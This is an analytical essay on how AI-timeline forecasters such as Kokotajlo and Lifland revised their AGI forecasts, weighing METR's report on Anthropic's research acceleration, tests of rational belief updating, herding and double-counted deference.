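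METR's record gives some grounds for trust. The organization is funded by donations and doesn't take payment for its assessments, according to KSL. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research was not adequately supported, and criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing. In a second review, published on the same day as the November report, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, which it had put at less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez writes that METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers, so the public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2.

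There are also reasons for caution. METR depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models. Anthropic decided what to share, and the two people METR worked with most closely were the company's own specialists in measuring this acceleration. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors. But the company had promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time AI let it make two years' research progress in one, so reporting that pace creates expensive obligations. Rodriguez reports that later in the autumn, Anthropic said in a filing for the share sale that it had reached that threshold, partly because of what it expected from its next models. It said only that it was evaluating the implications.

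Anthropic had relied on private evidence before, in support of a less alarming conclusion. When it announced Mythos Preview, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance. *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Anthropic's admission that its most direct evidence for this was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Someone who accepted Anthropic's word in the spring because it suggested that AI was not yet speeding up research would need a reason to reject METR's word in November.

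Publishing the redacted evidence would not settle the matter either. METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project now believe in the doubling, but the team still disagrees after seeing the same data.

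## Did evidence or pressure move the forecasts?

Kokotajlo and Lifland have each changed their AGI forecasts about ten times since 2018. It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a forecaster moved a date because of a new benchmark result, because critics mocked it, or because friends had moved theirs. But both men have published enough dates and reasons to allow some checks.

### Eight years of medians

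The tables sort each stated reason into one or more of five kinds: new data, a better argument, a corrected model, deference (trusting a particular person's judgment) and company kept (drifting toward the views of the people around you). AGI means TED-AI in the later rows and looser ideas of human-level AI in the earlier ones.

| Kokotajlo | Median for AGI | Stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
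| 2018 | About 2070 | None on record | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | None on record | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None on record | Unknown |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None on record | Unknown |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None on record, but he joined OpenAI that year | Unknown |
| February 2025 | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument | Better argument |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Greenblatt's reading of the year's progress, after a talk with him | New data, deference |
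| November 2025 | 2030 | Events running slower than the AI 2027 scenario | New data |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | The AI Futures Model | Corrected model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | New AI models keeping to the fast trend | New data |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Forecasts based on uplift and revenue | Better argument |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic | New data, deference to METR |

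| Lifland | Median for AGI | Stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Distrust of the people who held short timelines | Deference in reverse |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU | New data |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and Cotra's shorter timelines | New data, deference |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines | Company kept |
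| December 2024 | 2032 | Early dates from drafts of the AI 2027 model, and high RE-Bench scores | Better argument, new data |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Early dates from the finished model | Better argument |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Errors in that model, and evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers | Corrected model, new data |
| November 2025 | 2035 | First results from the AI Futures Model | Corrected model |
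| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | New AI models keeping to the fast trend | New data |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Forecasts based on uplift and revenue | Better argument |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic | New data, deference to METR |

(The April 2026 dates subtract the year and a half by which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* said both medians had moved. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave one range covering all the authors.)

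Kokotajlo's largest revisions have no stated reason. His median fell by about 40 years between 2018 and late 2020, though part of that fall may not be real. Lifland inferred each of the first two dates from a single probability that Kokotajlo had entered on Metaculus for human-level AI by 2040. That probability rose from 30% to 40%, which moved the inferred median twenty years earlier. The November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", which isn't the same event as AGI.

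The reason a forecaster gives for a revision may not be the real one. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025, he credited the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, then added that it had probably convinced him because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions.

Lifland acknowledges that social influence has affected his forecasts, pushing them both later and earlier. In 2021 he was suspicious of the people who held short timelines, which was reasonable. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that groups selected for optimism about AI give medians around two decades too early. By 2024 he was spending a lot of time with people who held short timelines, and he thinks this partly explains why his median moved from 2038 to 2035.

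Those three years are about a tenth of the 29 years by which his median fell between 2021 and April 2025, but about a fifth of the 14-year wait he still expected in early 2024. He also says he has forgotten exactly why he cut his median by 12 years in January 2024. That revision accounts for about two-fifths of the total fall, and the people around him may have influenced it more than he recalls.

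### What critics alleged

Most of the accusations were that the authors had exaggerated how soon AGI would come. In mid-2025 a forum commenter asked whether they had believed the 2027 date or chosen one close enough to scare people. Another asked whether AI 2027 could have reflected Kokotajlo's real opinion if his timeline had lengthened so soon afterward. Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, and that over the previous year his median had shifted later by about a year, to the end of 2028.

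A later critic found it "a bit disingenuous" to set the scenario in the most likely year when both men's medians were later. Lifland answered that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles was acceptable if the authors were open about it. He also said he had probably given some weight to the importance of telling people that things could get crazy very soon, though he wasn't sure this had affected his decision. A wish to persuade may therefore have helped keep the story in 2027, but that is different from changing a forecast.

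Nobody seems to have made a credible case that ridicule made forecasters lengthen their timelines in 2025, and the order of events is evidence against it. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 two months before the scenario came out. Krishnan and others mocked its title in response to the post in which he said he had already moved to 2030. Lifland's July revision did follow public criticism from titotal, but titotal had found real errors that needed correcting regardless of who found them.

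Critics of the forecasts have also vouched for the forecasters. Naam, who thinks their charts are badly wrong, calls them competent and honest. This is weak evidence of their honesty, since Naam can't see their motives any better than other readers can.

The desire for relief is a more plausible motive than the fear of ridicule. Kokotajlo said in 2025 that it was "really nice, psychologically" to have timelines that were lengthening again, and that METR's first time-horizon graph had left him slightly relieved. People who fear AGI would like it to come later, and might too readily accept arguments that it will. But a desire for relief can't explain the revision of November 2026, which he said left him "scared, sad, and angry".

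### Triggers named in advance

A forecaster who says beforehand what would change the forecast can less easily invent a reason for changing it afterward. In the spring of 2025, a reader asked Kokotajlo whether METR's new results would shorten his timeline. He said he would wait for the summer and shorten it if the trend was accelerating.

In August Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline even though time horizons were doubling faster than the year before, so he appears to have broken his own rule. But by Greenblatt's calculation they were doubling about every 4.4 months, close to the 4.5 months that the AI 2027 model had already assumed. Greenblatt also stressed on LessWrong that the year had brought no very large jumps. Kokotajlo could fairly say that the trend hadn't accelerated beyond what he expected, but he had never said how fast it would have to be to count, so nobody can check whether he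 followed his rule.

The group did better in August 2026, when it published full probability distributions and the model behind them. The distributions gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup that METR's report later implied, so outsiders could see that the group had a reason to revise and roughly how surprised it should have been.

### Moving in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier for years, then later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Steady pressure from one side should have pushed the forecasts in only one direction.

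In the months around the launch of AI 2027, the same timelines model led Lifland and Kokotajlo to revise their forecasts in opposite directions. Lifland's median went from 2035 to 2031, largely because the model gave earlier dates than he expected. Kokotajlo's went from 2027 to 2028 because half of the model, benchmarks-and-gaps, persuaded him that AGI was further off. Outside ridicule is unlikely to have caused opposite revisions, but an unspoken compromise between the two colleagues might have, since their forecasts moved closer together. The episode is therefore better evidence against pressure from outside the group than against pressure within it.

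Lifland's five consecutive moves to earlier dates, from July 2022 to April 2025, look less like sound forecasting. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in 16. Rational forecasters can have such runs, because many small moves one way may balance the risk of a rare large move the other way. But it's more likely that he gave up his 2021 discount too slowly.

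Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls people's updates after METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". He endorsed the report at first, then backed away within three weeks after more thought and new evidence. Part of that evidence was that Google DeepMind had caught up on public benchmarks, which is hard to explain if stronger internal AI had put Anthropic and OpenAI too far ahead to reach. The charge of asymmetry may fit some people who reacted to the report, but it doesn't fit Kokotajlo and Lifland over the two years, since they had moved their forecasts later when progress disappointed them.

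### Whether the size fits the evidence

In January 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%. In November the authors' figures ran from 35% to 65%. Going from 20% to 35% multiplies the odds by about 2, and going to 65% multiplies them by about 7. His probability had probably risen above 20% by the autumn, which would make the factor smaller. A factor of this size is reasonable for someone who trusts METR and thinks the report bears directly on AGI.

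Tadepalli disputes the second condition. The report is about how much AI speeds up AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an SAR to AI that is expert at everything. Someone who thinks that step needs slow data collection in other fields has learned little about it from Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle view, having moved strongly toward an early date for automated AI research but only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion to follow.

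Tadepalli also thinks METR gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. He calculates that if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. A company whose researchers are becoming more productive has good reason to give them more of it. He also cites a survey in which OpenAI's median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He converts this to a speedup of about 1.3 in researchers' own work, far below the 7 he had used when he endorsed METR's result. However, the survey compares new AI with older AI, so it leaves out any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided, and it isn't direct evidence about Anthropic.

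A revision can also be too large. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz wrote that people making a major update were probably right to do so, but that needing one showed they had been wrong before. A few days later, in *AI #194*, he added that there had been "too much updating", and that only part of it was people catching up.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Even without outside pressure, a forecaster with that habit would revise too much after each new benchmark score and too little after a result that mattered more.

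### How much a rational forecaster should move

It is possible to check a forecaster's movements without judging the evidence at all. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting more certain. Let $\pi_t$ be someone's probability at time $t$ for one fixed event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty is $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster the two balance in expectation:

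$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\right]=E\left[\pi_0(1-\pi_0)-\pi_T(1-\pi_T)\right]$$

The proof is short. For a single step, a little algebra shows that movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

$$(2\pi_t-1)(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1})$$

A rational forecaster can't expect tomorrow's probability to be higher or lower on average than today's, because a forecaster who expected to raise it should have raised it already. The second bracket therefore averages zero for every value of $\pi_t$, and so does the sum over all the steps.

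Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both come up heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

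The medians in the tables can't be tested this way. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however volatile, could come from a rational person in some environment, because nobody can judge the size of a change without knowing how spread out the possibilities are. Medians have the same problem. A jump from 2050 to 2030 could reflect a large change of belief or, if the distribution is flat enough, a small one.

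Greenblatt's forecasts do provide a series for one fixed event, the full automation of AI research by the start of 2029:

| Date | Probability | Total movement | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 0 | 0.188 |
| August 2025 | 15% | 0.010 | 0.128 |
| Spring 2026 | 26% | 0.022 | 0.192 |

He revised his forecast twice and ended up slightly less certain than he began. He moved more than the change in his uncertainty justified, but only by a small amount. A rational forecaster who starts at 25% should expect total movement of 0.188 by the time the answer is known, and these two revisions added up to about 12% of that.

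Suppose he then moved to 60% (an invented figure) after METR's report, and the milestone failed to arrive. His total would reach about 0.5. A rational forecaster could exceed that as often as 38% of the time, since the chance of a total above $x$ is at most the expected total divided by $x$. For someone who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin show that a total above 2.69 would be grounds for suspicion, because a rational forecaster would exceed it less than 5% of the time. Reaching that total would take about eleven swings between 25% and 75%. A single AGI forecast with a few revisions will almost never fail this test, and a forecaster who barely moves can't fail it on one question.

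The test works better on many forecasts together. In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others. Overreacting to news produces this excess, and so does forgetting what you believed before, so excess movement in AI forecasts wouldn't by itself show that anyone had pressured the forecasters.

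### Private forecasts and the rewards for moving

A forecaster who gives in to pressure might publish one date and plan around another. Outsiders rarely see private forecasts, but they can sometimes check public ones against the forecaster's decisions. In February 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because he thought AGI would become 50% likely around then. This was consistent with his public median at the time, which was 2027.

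His departure from OpenAI is another check on whether pressure moved his forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, the company limited what he could say publicly about the future while he worked there. His median was 2027 before he left in mid-2024 and was still 2027 the following January. However, it had moved from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined, and he has not said how much of that change came from what he saw there and how much from the people he met.

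In 2025, Kokotajlo had little to gain from moving his forecast to a later date, which made the title of his best-known work look wrong and made him easy to mock. Self-interest is harder to rule out for the November 2026 revision, because it made the title look right again and supported the pause in AI development that its authors called for in the same post. They also published it five days after METR's report, outside their planned quarterly schedule, and warned that the modeling might contain errors. Keeping to the schedule would have made it harder to pick a favorable moment. They cited urgency, which is what one would expect from people who believed their own forecast.

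Forecasters with short timelines also risk losing credibility soon. Mowshowitz warned that if 2027 passes quietly, some people will say that everyone who took the possibility seriously has been discredited. He thinks they should lose some credibility, about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance, while others gave him almost none. For example, if one forecaster gives an SAR in 2027 a 60% chance and another gives it 10%, a year without one is 2.25 times as likely under the second forecast (90% versus 40%).

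### Herding

Economists have studied the same pressures among professional forecasters. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled managers who want to look competent. Competent managers tend to notice the same things, so one who is wrong alone looks worse than one who is wrong with everyone else. A manager can therefore benefit from ignoring their own information and copying others. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs over a bold forecast.

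The desire for publicity can push forecasters away from the consensus. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) found that economic forecasters whose employers gained most from press attention deviated most from the consensus.

Kokotajlo runs a small nonprofit that relies on public attention, so the study of publicity fits his position better than the studies of careers. That study would predict that he'd stay far from the consensus, but in 2025 he moved toward it. He may face different incentives within his own circle. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI takeover as a small world, and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. Someone in such a circle may have more to lose by disagreeing with friends than with newspapers.

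Herding and honest discussion both bring forecasts together, so either could explain the shrinking gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland. The two have kept publishing separate forecasts, and in August 2026 they still disagreed by two years about when an Automated Coder would arrive. In November all the authors expected an SAR in the same year, which could reflect one strong piece of evidence or fear spreading among colleagues. Their AGI estimates still ranged from 35% to 65%, which is some evidence that they had not simply settled on a shared answer.

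### When deference counts twice

Deferring to someone uses evidence if that person has seen or understood something you haven't, and would have said something else had the facts been different. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* applies this to researchers at AI companies. If none of them expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count a little in favor. The update gives their view only a little weight because many other researchers have longer timelines.

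When people pass on a conclusion without the reasons for it, others can count the same evidence twice. Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, each give AGI a 20% chance of arriving soon. A reads a report that is six times as likely to appear if AGI is near as if it isn't, and moves to 60%. B hasn't read it but trusts A, and moves to 60% too. C hears from both, assumes that each found separate evidence worth a factor of six, and moves to 90%. But A's and B's forecasts both rest on the same report, so C should have moved only to 60%.

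In the August 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo chose a 5-month doubling time for coding uplift instead of 3.5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In the simplest version of the method, that choice moves the date of an Automated Coder about six months later. It was a sensible way to allow for possible exaggeration in staff surveys, and he disclosed it. But anyone who averages Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's counts part of Lifland's opinion twice, and if Lifland moved toward Kokotajlo's 5 months, he would be deferring partly to his own opinion.

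Double counting was a larger problem after METR's report. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Davidson all shortened their timelines within two weeks, and all cited it. A reader who treats their revisions as four independent pieces of evidence counts METR's judgment four times. Their own views of what the report implies are worth something, but much less than four separate investigations would be.

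Ord argues for a more general kind of deference. He points out that well-informed people have disagreed about timelines for years, and that anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that equally informed people who disagree with them are nearly always wrong. He concludes that most people should have "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones, and suggests that a mixture of the forecasts from the 2023 debate would be a decent start. In that debate, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%, for an average of 25%. Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three to a hundred years away.

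Averaging avoids C's mistake because an average can never be more extreme than the most extreme forecast in it. But when forecasters hold different evidence, the average can be too moderate. If two forecasters both start at 20% and each reaches 60% because of unrelated findings, someone who knows both findings should go to 90%, but the average is only 60%. The right answer therefore depends on how much of the evidence is shared, which readers can't judge from the dates alone.

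One reader who agreed with much of Ord's argument gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and said that deferring to other experts barely changed this forecast. Deferring widened the distribution a little and moved the median somewhat later, but it also raised the chance of a very early date. The reader publishes numbers closer to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, to avoid setting off a chain of deference. They admitted that such views are never fully separate from other people's, because they had formed even these by talking to a wide range of people.
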